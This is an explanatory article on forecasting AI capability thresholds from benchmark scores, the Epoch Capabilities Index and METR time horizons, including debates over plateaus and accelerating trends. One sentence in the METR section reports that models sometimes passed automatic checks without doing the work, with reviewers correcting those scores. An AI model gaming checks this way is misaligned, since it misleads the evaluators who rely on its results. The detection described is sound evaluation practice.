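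The SWE-bench date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecast looks excellent, although the best scores didn't follow the predicted path. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 87% for January 2026, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Mythos Preview then scored 93.9%, a 13-point jump that no smooth curve would have predicted. A contributor to *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong discussion, had expected the benchmark to saturate well below 100% and hadn't been sure that such a high score was possible. If Anthropic had released the model six months later, the same method would have looked mediocre.

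On Cybench, the forecast was too late even at the early end of its interval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, and the model solved every Cybench task that Anthropic ran. AI World describes this as a result over 30 attempts, but Anthropic's later figures also give Opus 4.6 a 100% success rate on single attempts. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, because its systems could not support the rest. Those 35 are 87.5% of the total, so the model would need to solve one of the other five to reach 90%, which seems very likely. Even if we counted only Mythos Preview, which also scored 100%, the crossing date would be April 2026, eight months before the forecast.

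Epoch AI lists 1.13 as the best RE-Bench score for 2025, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but that result covers only five of the seven tasks. The model's overall score would fall below 1.0 only if it averaged less than about 0.68 on the other two. The date lies inside the forecast's interval, but the interval was almost eight years wide.

Some of the error must have come from at least one of the conversion curves, not just from the general capability trend. If the only error had been that capability rose faster than the forecast line, the scores on all three benchmarks would have been higher than expected. But the SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 was 6 points below the January forecast, while Cybench was 16 points above its forecast (82% against 66%) and RE-Bench was 0.40 above (1.13 against 0.73).

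Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative. Almost all of their data came from models that improved mainly through larger training runs. OpenAI's o1 had just introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the forecasting method did not account for them. The warning fits the two late dates, and it fits even better with the low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which implied a score of about 62% in late April 2026. Vals AI measured 82.6% for GPT-5.5, released that month, using a minimal scaffold. The setups differ, but a gap of 20 points suggests that newer models can do without much of the help that elaborate scaffolds gave older ones.

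Three dates are too few to show whether the two-step method beats a direct fit in real use. The forecasts also share a single capability trend, so they provide less evidence than three independent forecasts would.

### One scale for models that never took the same test

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a general score for comparing models over long periods. It is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Unlike Elo, it needs no human votes, and it works even when most results are missing. The paper's data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

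The index comes from item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It applies the conversion curve from the two-step method to every benchmark at once:

score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b))

*C*_m is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*_b is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

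Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark, model C has taken only a hard one, and both scored 50%. Model B has taken both benchmarks, scoring 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B's capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, because the logit of 0.88 is 2, and two units below the hard benchmark's. A's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty and C's equals the hard benchmark's, so C is four units more capable than A.

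With only one linking model, anything odd about B's results would distort the comparison between A and C. The real data contain many links, which are never perfectly consistent. The fitting procedure starts every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together until the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values. To ensure enough links, the paper leaves out models with three or fewer benchmark results.

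The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, yet the capability of frontier models rises in roughly a straight line over time, which supports the assumption behind the first step. The formula also reproduces the actual scores reasonably well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian method, which gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, since scores near 0% or 100% are poor at distinguishing models. The method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

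### What fixes the units, and why old scores move

The benchmark scores alone can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so researchers have to set both by convention. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predicted scores either. The paper gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

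These conventions make ratios between scores meaningless. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that doesn't make it 15% more capable, because different anchors would have given a different percentage. Differences between scores can be compared, at least within the model's assumptions. Epoch AI explains that a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

The scores of old models also change, because all capabilities, difficulties and slopes are estimated together. If new results show that a benchmark is harder than it seemed, scores rise for every model that did well on it, including those that haven't been retested. The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. According to the paper, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the underlying results would be the same.

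o3 has an ECI of 144.3 in an older Epoch AI dataset, whose newest models date from September 2025, and 147.1 in Epoch AI's data from September 2026. The 2.8-point difference equals more than two months of progress at the recent pace.

Such shifts can change which model crossed a threshold first. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached a record 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, both scores had risen by more than a point, putting GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. Since GPT-5.5 Pro came out on April 23 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9, Claude Fable 5 was the first model to reach 161 in the June data but not in the September data. Anyone writing a threshold question about the ECI therefore has to specify which data release will settle it.

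### The forecast for October 2028

In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the capability trend three years ahead, using only models that were the best available when they were released. Their capability had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and one year's gain was about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper forecasts a capability of about 4.4 units by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Its text gives the rise as 1.65 units and a chart caption gives it as 1.8, so the central estimate is precise only to about a tenth of a unit. The uncertainty in the slope matters more, because over three years it alone gives a range from about 4.0 to 4.7.

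The paper also translates this forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The main assumption is that the straight line will continue. The forecast doesn't model what drives the trend, so it can't predict a slowdown in the growth of computing power or a speed-up from AI systems that help with AI research. The paper calls the forecast naive for this reason. The same method, applied in September 2024 just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The forecast also assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities well enough.

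The forecast still has almost two years to run, but a rough check is possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 points. A capability of 4.4 units corresponds to an ECI of roughly 192, and the line to that score passes through about 165 in November 2026. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the actual record that month was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so progress has been faster than forecast so far.

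### From 174 to 190

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the frontier will reach an ECI of 190. Since September 2024, it has advanced by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The remaining distance from 174 is 16 points:

(190 − 174) / 14 = 1.14 years

That is about 14 months, which puts the crossing around the start of 2028.

The answer depends on the starting point, though. The calculation starts from the latest record, but a forecaster could instead start from the trend line, which runs through the middle of the records. For November 12, 2026, Epoch AI's line gives 168.0, with 90% of new frontier models expected to score between 164.5 and 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range. Starting from the line leaves 22 points to go, which puts the crossing about 19 months later, in June 2028.

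A forecast that starts from the record score assumes that the frontier will keep its current lead over the trend line, while one that starts from the line assumes that the lead was luck and will disappear. One model that far above the line isn't enough evidence to decide between them, and its score may be an early sign that the trend has become steeper. The record and the line also come from different data releases. Epoch AI fitted the line to data from September 1, so part of the six-point gap could come from a shift in the scale.

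### What a score of 190 means on a particular benchmark

The ECI scale has no maximum, and its scores are not percentages. The increase from 174 to 190 is four fifths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. To find out what a score of 190 implies for a particular benchmark, a forecaster has to convert it using that benchmark's conversion curve.

Epoch AI gives the curves for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on colored grids. The two benchmarks are equally difficult, in that a model with an ECI of 145.4 should score 50% on either. But ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, compared with 0.08 for WeirdML, so its scores rise much faster with ECI. The other figures in the table follow from the formula and Epoch AI's trend line.

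| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| ECI needed for an expected score of 50% | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| ECI needed for an expected score of 90% | about 173 | about 156 |
| Trend line reaches 90% | spring 2027 | January 2026 |
| Expected score at ECI 174 | 91% | over 99% |
| Expected score at ECI 190 | 97% | over 99% |

The trend line reaches 50% on both benchmarks on the same day in April 2025, but it reaches 90% on WeirdML more than a year later than on ARC-AGI. A forecaster who knew only the benchmarks' average difficulty would not foresee this gap. The table also shows that a rise from 174 to 190 would change scores little on tests where frontier models already score near the maximum. Faulty tasks could keep the real scores below those in the table.

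The expected score is an average over models of equal capability, and individual models can be far from it. In the older dataset from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini and o3, both at their high settings, have almost the same ECI, 144.1 and 144.3. They score similarly on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, at 87% and 84%, but on FrontierMath GPT-5 mini scores 20% and o3 scores 10%. Epoch AI draws 90% bands around its conversion curves, but these show only the uncertainty in the average. A threshold forecast needs a wider band because the crossing depends on one model's score.

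Some of these differences are systematic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The date when the frontier crosses 90% on a coding test can therefore depend on which company is ahead. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which should give a better conversion when the threshold is in one of those fields.

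New, hard benchmarks remain difficult to forecast even with a general score, because scores near zero don't distinguish a very hard benchmark from a moderately hard one. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks may be too high for this reason, which would make the forecast dates for crossing their thresholds too late. The paper suggests using the general trend to forecast a benchmark with few results, after first checking whether models' specialties matter on it. If they do, extrapolating from the benchmark's own scores may work better.

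## How are time horizons extrapolated?

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in hours of human work, so planners can use it without conversion. An ECI score is of limited use to them until a forecaster converts it into a benchmark score. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

In November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, a model will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around September 2027. At the slower pace METR measured in 2025, a model would reach it around June 2028.

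### From timed people to a horizon

METR begins by timing people on tasks whose results a program can check, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR could not get valid times and used an expert's estimate instead.

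The people METR hires come to each task with little or no background. Someone who already knew the project would usually be quicker, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Next, METR runs each model six times on every task, in a scaffold with limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed the automatic check without doing the work, and correct the scores. The result does not depend on how long the model takes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

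METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

This is the same logit as in benchmark forecasts, with the length of the task in place of the date. Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *α* reflects the model's overall ability, and *β* is the drop in the logit each time the task doubles in length. For a success rate *q*, the horizon *H*_q is the value of *t* at which the curve passes through *q*:

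log₂(*H*_q) = ( *α* − logit(*q*) ) / *β*

At 50% the logit is zero, so the formula reduces to *α*/*β*.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve, with a *β* of about 0.56. Because the curve is symmetrical, they also imply that GPT-5 would succeed on about 20% of tasks that take people 12.5 hours.

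A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated runs were independent, the fitted curves would predict all successes or all failures in about 60% of the sets of runs. The actual share was 83%, so letting a model retry a task helps less than you would expect from its average success rate.

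### The scale has no ceiling, but the tasks do

A task can always be longer, so the time horizon scale has no maximum equivalent to a score of 100%. Forecasters can therefore fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon without guessing a maximum.

However, the tasks METR has built only go up to a certain length. Those behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its fitted curve falls to 50% success only at lengths beyond them, and a handful of failures determines how far beyond. If a model solved every task, any sufficiently long horizon would fit its results about equally well.

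METR's suite was nearly saturated by March 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious way to measure stronger models, but timing people on such tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, estimates that two timed attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost a million dollars. METR's November suite includes much longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the suite's human times are estimates. The longer tasks let the suite distinguish between stronger models,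 but the estimated times make those models' time horizons less certain.

### From seven months to 3.6

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that frontier horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. At that pace, the frontier would have reached about seven hours by November 2026.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest estimates, with horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder task suite and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growing from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, so the reported pace is somewhat faster than the average over that period. This is only a rough check because the two horizons come from different suites. *(Updated) METR's data can't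 distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), an independent analysis of METR's earlier data, estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months.

The new results represent 27 hours of human work, which is closer to three and a half working days than to the rough working week Faisal describes.

The 27 hours also apply only to tasks with answers that METR can check. Models did much worse when METR separately tested them on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline on the design task, which is some progress, since every model a year earlier had fallen clearly short. But METR has only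 a few tasks that call for judgment, so a forecaster can't yet estimate a doubling time for them.

### From 27 hours to a working month

If the horizon is *H*₀ on date *t*₀ and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a threshold *H*\* on the date

*T* = *t*₀ + *d* · log₂( *H*\* / *H*₀ )

A working month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, or 2.63 doublings. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9.5 months, so the crossing date is early September 2027, counting from METR's report of November 20, 2026. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, it takes about 18 months, so the date is about June 2028. METR's earlier extrapolation of the long-run trend had put the same crossing in 2030.

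Strictly, the count should start when the company released the 27-hour model, not when METR published its report. If the release came two months before the report, both dates move two months earlier.

A twofold error in the estimate of today's horizon shifts the forecast date by one doubling time, however distant the threshold is. If the true horizon is 13.5 hours, half the estimate, reaching the threshold takes one more doubling, and at the recent pace the date moves from early September to late December 2027. If it is 54 hours, one fewer doubling is needed and the date moves to May. Such errors matter less when progress is faster, because a doubling takes 3.6 months at the recent pace and seven at the old one.

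Errors of this size are plausible. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and tested the effect of making all the human times longer or shorter by about as much as people differ from one another. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3, which shifts the crossing date by a little over four months at the recent pace.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A 10% error in the doubling time would move the date when the horizon reaches a working month by about one month. Unlike the effect of an error in the starting level, this effect grows the further ahead the forecast goes. The date for a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings away, would move by more than two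 months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an upper limit of 30 weeks. If those are 40-hour working weeks, the horizon would have to double about every five months to reach 17 weeks from 27 hours, which is between the two doubling times here. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would be more than a working year by October 2028, well above the upper limit.

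A horizon of a working month would also mean less than the name suggests. A task has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration, as METR (2026) pointed out in a note on the measure's limits. None of the tasks covered by that note involved interacting with a person, so they could not show whether a model with a very long horizon would need a manager's feedback while working.

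### Why 80% reliability comes later

A model is more reliable on shorter tasks, so its 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. In the logistic formula, the two horizons differ by logit(0.8)/*β* ≈ 1.39/*β* doublings. If *β* stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon follows the same trend as the 50% horizon with a fixed delay. METR finds very similar trends for the two.

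GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, or about 2.5 doublings longer. That ratio may since have grown to about ten. Earlier in 2026, METR's best 80% horizon was about 1 hour and 10 minutes, which gives the higher ratio if it belonged to Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. Dividing the 27-hour figure from November by these two ratios gives a current 80% horizon of 2.6 to 4.9 hours.

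| Success rate on 167-hour tasks | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 80%, if the ratio is 5.5 | 5.1 | May 2028 | November 2029 |
| 80%, if the ratio is 10 | 6.0 | September 2028 | May 2030 |

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore delays the crossing by 9 to 12 months at the recent pace and by 17 to 24 months at the old one.

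The true delay could be longer. Moss points out that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, so Moss argues that its 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Even a correction this large would move the forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it would lower all the horizons together. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also found that 80% horizons depend more on modeling choices than 50% horizons do.

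METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 80% horizon looks far shorter on the work AI companies give their own models than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, converted from ECI scores. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure looks much too high, since METR's November results put even the 50% horizon at no more than 27 hours. But if the 80% horizon on METR's tasks were 2.6 to 4.9 hours, it would still be 13 to 33 times as long as the internal ones.

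Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as written. Requests at work often leave out information, and some have no achievable answer. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon, just as faulty tasks can keep a benchmark's ceiling below a threshold. A 50% horizon would still exist, which makes it the safer measure for comparing models. Even 80% may be too low for a company that wants to hand over work without checking all of it.

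### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 6 would then be as big a step for an AI system as going from 3 hours to 6. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in METR's public data. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve *f*:

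ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂(*t*))

The curve *f* converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for an AI system. It is a spline, which is several short curves joined smoothly. It can bend but never decreases, and it is the same for all 26 systems. In a second version, Nguyen and Fithian also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounted for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs.

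The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task in the suite is barely harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked the result by fitting the curves to some families of tasks and predicting success on the others. Both versions of the new model beat a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to be conclusive. The flexible and straight-line versions nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch changes the past trend more than the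 current starting point for extrapolation.

A forecast depends more on the difficulty of the next, longer tasks. If AI ability rises steadily, the horizon grows quickly where *f* is flat and slowly where it is steep. A straight line through past horizons therefore gives the right date only if each doubling of task length keeps adding the same amount of difficulty. The longest tasks in the data that Nguyen and Fithian used took people about 30 hours, so most of the range from 27 to 167 hours lies beyond that data. They see no reason to assume that new, longer tasks would continue the straight line.

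If each doubling of the time horizon beyond 27 hours is one and a half times as hard as the earlier doublings, the 2.63 doublings needed to reach a working month take as long as 3.9 ordinary ones. The crossing then moves from September 2027 to late January 2028, even though AI progress has not slowed. If each doubling is only half as hard as the earlier ones, the crossing comes in April 2027.

A forecaster could instead extrapolate ability, the *α* in the formula. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to fit METR's chart, the two sets of values were almost identical, with one accounting for 99.6% of the variation in the other. The straight line on METR's chart may therefore describe steady growth in ability better than growth in hours. But for a threshold of 167 hours, the forecaster would still have to convert ability to human time, as in the two-step method for benchmarks,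 and that conversion is least certain for the longest tasks.

METR's new suite should help extend the curve, but errors in the suite's estimated human times could distort the curve. If experts overestimate how long people would need for the longest tasks, those tasks will seem easy for their length, and the horizons will be overestimated.

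## Will the trend hold until the threshold is reached?

The crossing dates for an ECI of 190 and for a time horizon of one working month both assume that the trend line will keep its present slope. Some researchers expect the line to plateau, and others expect it to steepen. So far, the best-known forecast of a plateau has failed, and the line has steepened at least once. A gradual change in slope has little effect on the crossing date for a threshold less than a year away, but it can move the date for a distant threshold by years.

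### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to their time horizons:

*h* = *γ* · *σ*(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂)

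Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date, *γ* is the ceiling, and *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ set the curve's steepness and timing. The curve gets steeper until its inflection point, at half the ceiling, and then starts to level off. Ge and colleagues place that point at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

METR had tried the same kind of curve in its original 2025 paper and found an inflection point far in the future. It also noted that early logistic growth looks just like exponential growth. In the formula *σ*(*x*) = *e*ˣ / (1 + *e*ˣ), the denominator is close to 1 when the curve is far below its ceiling, so *σ*(*x*) is close to *e*ˣ. At a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only 10% below the early exponential. At the inflection point, it is lower by a factor of two. Even that difference is easy to miss, since METR's 95% interval for one model, Claude Opus 4.6,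 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The early inflection date is largely due to the choice of scale. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizons themselves, which gives almost all the weight to the last few models, since the early horizons were only seconds or minutes long. METR minimized the error in the logarithms, where every doubling counts equally. The logistic curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18, but METR didn't try to minimize the error in minutes, and its curve has one fewer parameter. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair. The same problem affects another of their models, which includes METR's exponential as a limiting case and so should fit at least as well. Its squared error is more than eight times that of METR's exponential because they fitted it to the success rates on individual tasks, not to the horizons.

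Their argument about causes is more interesting than the curve. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own logistic curve. They prove that a product of several such curves, with inflection points spread out in time, grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually falling rate as the components level off one by one, and flattens after the last. In this account, improvement in base models was slowing in 2024 and reasoning training became the main source of growth, which will continue only if another breakthrough follows. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), a conference version, has a firmer title, but its stated aim is still to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

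### Later horizons against the curve

The fitted curve's ceiling is twice its height on June 6, 2025, which strictly limits the later horizons it can predict. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve passing through GPT-5's point must have a ceiling below about four and a half hours. Even if GPT-5 accounted for all of the curve's error, the ceiling would be under 5 hours and 15 minutes.

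METR estimated a horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval is slightly above the highest ceiling the fit allows. By November, the best public models had reached 27 hours, though on a new task suite.

METR's original exponential was also too low, giving only three hours for February 2026. The clearer test is whether the doubling time got longer or shorter. On a logistic curve it lengthens throughout, doubling by the inflection point, but in METR's data it shortened. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, half the original figure, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months in November. The essay also described a scenario in which the doubling time returns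 to seven months by the end of 2026, but METR's November results show no sign of that.

The two-part model is harder to dismiss. It puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, so fast growth until then is consistent with it. The slowdown it predicts should have begun by now, but a gradual slowdown would be hard to detect after only five months because each horizon estimate is so uncertain.

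### How long does an unexplained trend last?

Every exponential trend ends eventually, but it is hard to predict when. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes United Nations projections that repeatedly and wrongly showed falling birth rates leveling off, and energy forecasts that made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. Alexander ranks the curve by Ge and colleagues first among these failures. He picked these examples because the forecasts failed, but the essay also includes a trend that did plateau. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 kilometers per hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. The two-part model describes much the same mechanism.

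For a trend whose causes nobody understands, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, by which it will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version Alexander uses, a trend that is *a* years old lasts at least *s* more years with probability

*a* / (*a* + *s*)

Counting from 2019, the trend in AI is seven years old. Its median remaining life is therefore seven years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

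The rule is easy to apply to the ECI threshold of 190, which was 14 months away at the present pace, but the result depends heavily on when the trend is assumed to have started.

| Start of the trend | Age in November 2026 | Chance of a change within 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, when developers began scaling models up | 7 years | 14% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 2.2 years | 34% |
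| October 2025, a possible speed-up at Anthropic | 1.1 years | 51% |

A forecaster who uses the slope of 14 points a year should use the second row, because that slope dates only from September 2024. The threshold forecast should reflect the large, one-in-three chance of a change. The slope could also increase, so the chance of a change is no reason to move the date later. Alexander recommends the rule only for people who treat AI progress as a black box. Someone who can estimate the growth of data centers or the supply of chips should use those estimates.

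### Growth faster than exponential

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, drew on a model that extrapolates METR's time horizons. (A second model added the time needed to close the gaps between benchmarks and real work.) The time-horizon model gave a large share of its weight to a path on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, *n* doublings take

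*d* · (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.9, this total never exceeds 10*d*, however large *n* becomes. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after a time of 10*d*, which is 36 months if the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

An infinite horizon is conceivable, because an AI system that could do everything a skilled person can do, on projects of any length, would have no task length at which its success rate fell to 50%. The authors also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably requires few new skills, while going from one-day to two-day tasks may require more. The flexible curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data covers only tasks of up to about 30 hours, so it neither confirms nor refutes this. Faster growth could also come from AI systems that help with AI research.

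The table starts from 27 hours on November 20, 2026, and the first doubling takes 3.6 months in every column.

| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | August 2027 | early September 2027 | late September 2027 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | April 2028 | October 2028 | April 2029 |
| Working lifetime (80,000 hours) | December 2028 | May 2030 | November 2032 |

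For a threshold of a working month, the shape of the curve shifts the date by less than a month either way, much less than the choice between the recent doubling time and the old one does. For a threshold of a working lifetime, the dates are almost four years apart.

When the AI Futures Project built its model, the frontier was many doublings away from the abilities it was trying to date, so the choice between equal and shrinking doubling times had a large effect on the forecast. For example, if the horizon was one hour in March 2025, the first doubling takes seven months and the threshold is one working year, the crossing comes in the summer of 2031 with equal doubling times and in March 2029 with shrinking ones.

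The horizons measured since then don't settle which shape is right. The rise from one hour to 27 fits either equal doublings of 4.2 months or doublings that each took 10% less time than the last, falling from 5.1 months to 3.1. METR's recent estimate of 3.6 months lies between 4.2 and 3.1, and the change of task suite adds more error than the difference between those two figures. A single jump to a faster pace, followed by steady growth, would look much the same.

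### A break that has already happened

The ECI shows such a jump more clearly. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year with reasoning models, but Epoch AI found a pace of 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Part of the difference was a one-time gain in the record, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 to o1's 142.7 six months later. But the slope also changed. After that gain, the record kept rising quickly, by about 13 points a year from o1 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

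A forecaster in June 2024 who started from a frontier score of 130 and assumed growth of 6 points a year would have predicted that the frontier would reach 150 in October 2027. GPT-5 reached it in August 2025, more than two years earlier. The forecaster could not have foreseen this from the earlier scores, because a new training method caused the faster growth.

A break in the trend can be a one-time jump in scores or a change in slope, and the two affect later forecasts differently. If the frontier jumps by 6 points and then resumes its old pace of 14 a year, every later crossing comes about five months sooner. If the slope doubles, the remaining time to every threshold halves, so the forecast dates for the most distant thresholds move the most. Forecasters cannot tell the two cases apart from the first few scores after a break.

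### Has progress sped up again?

METR may have found a second break in the trend. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

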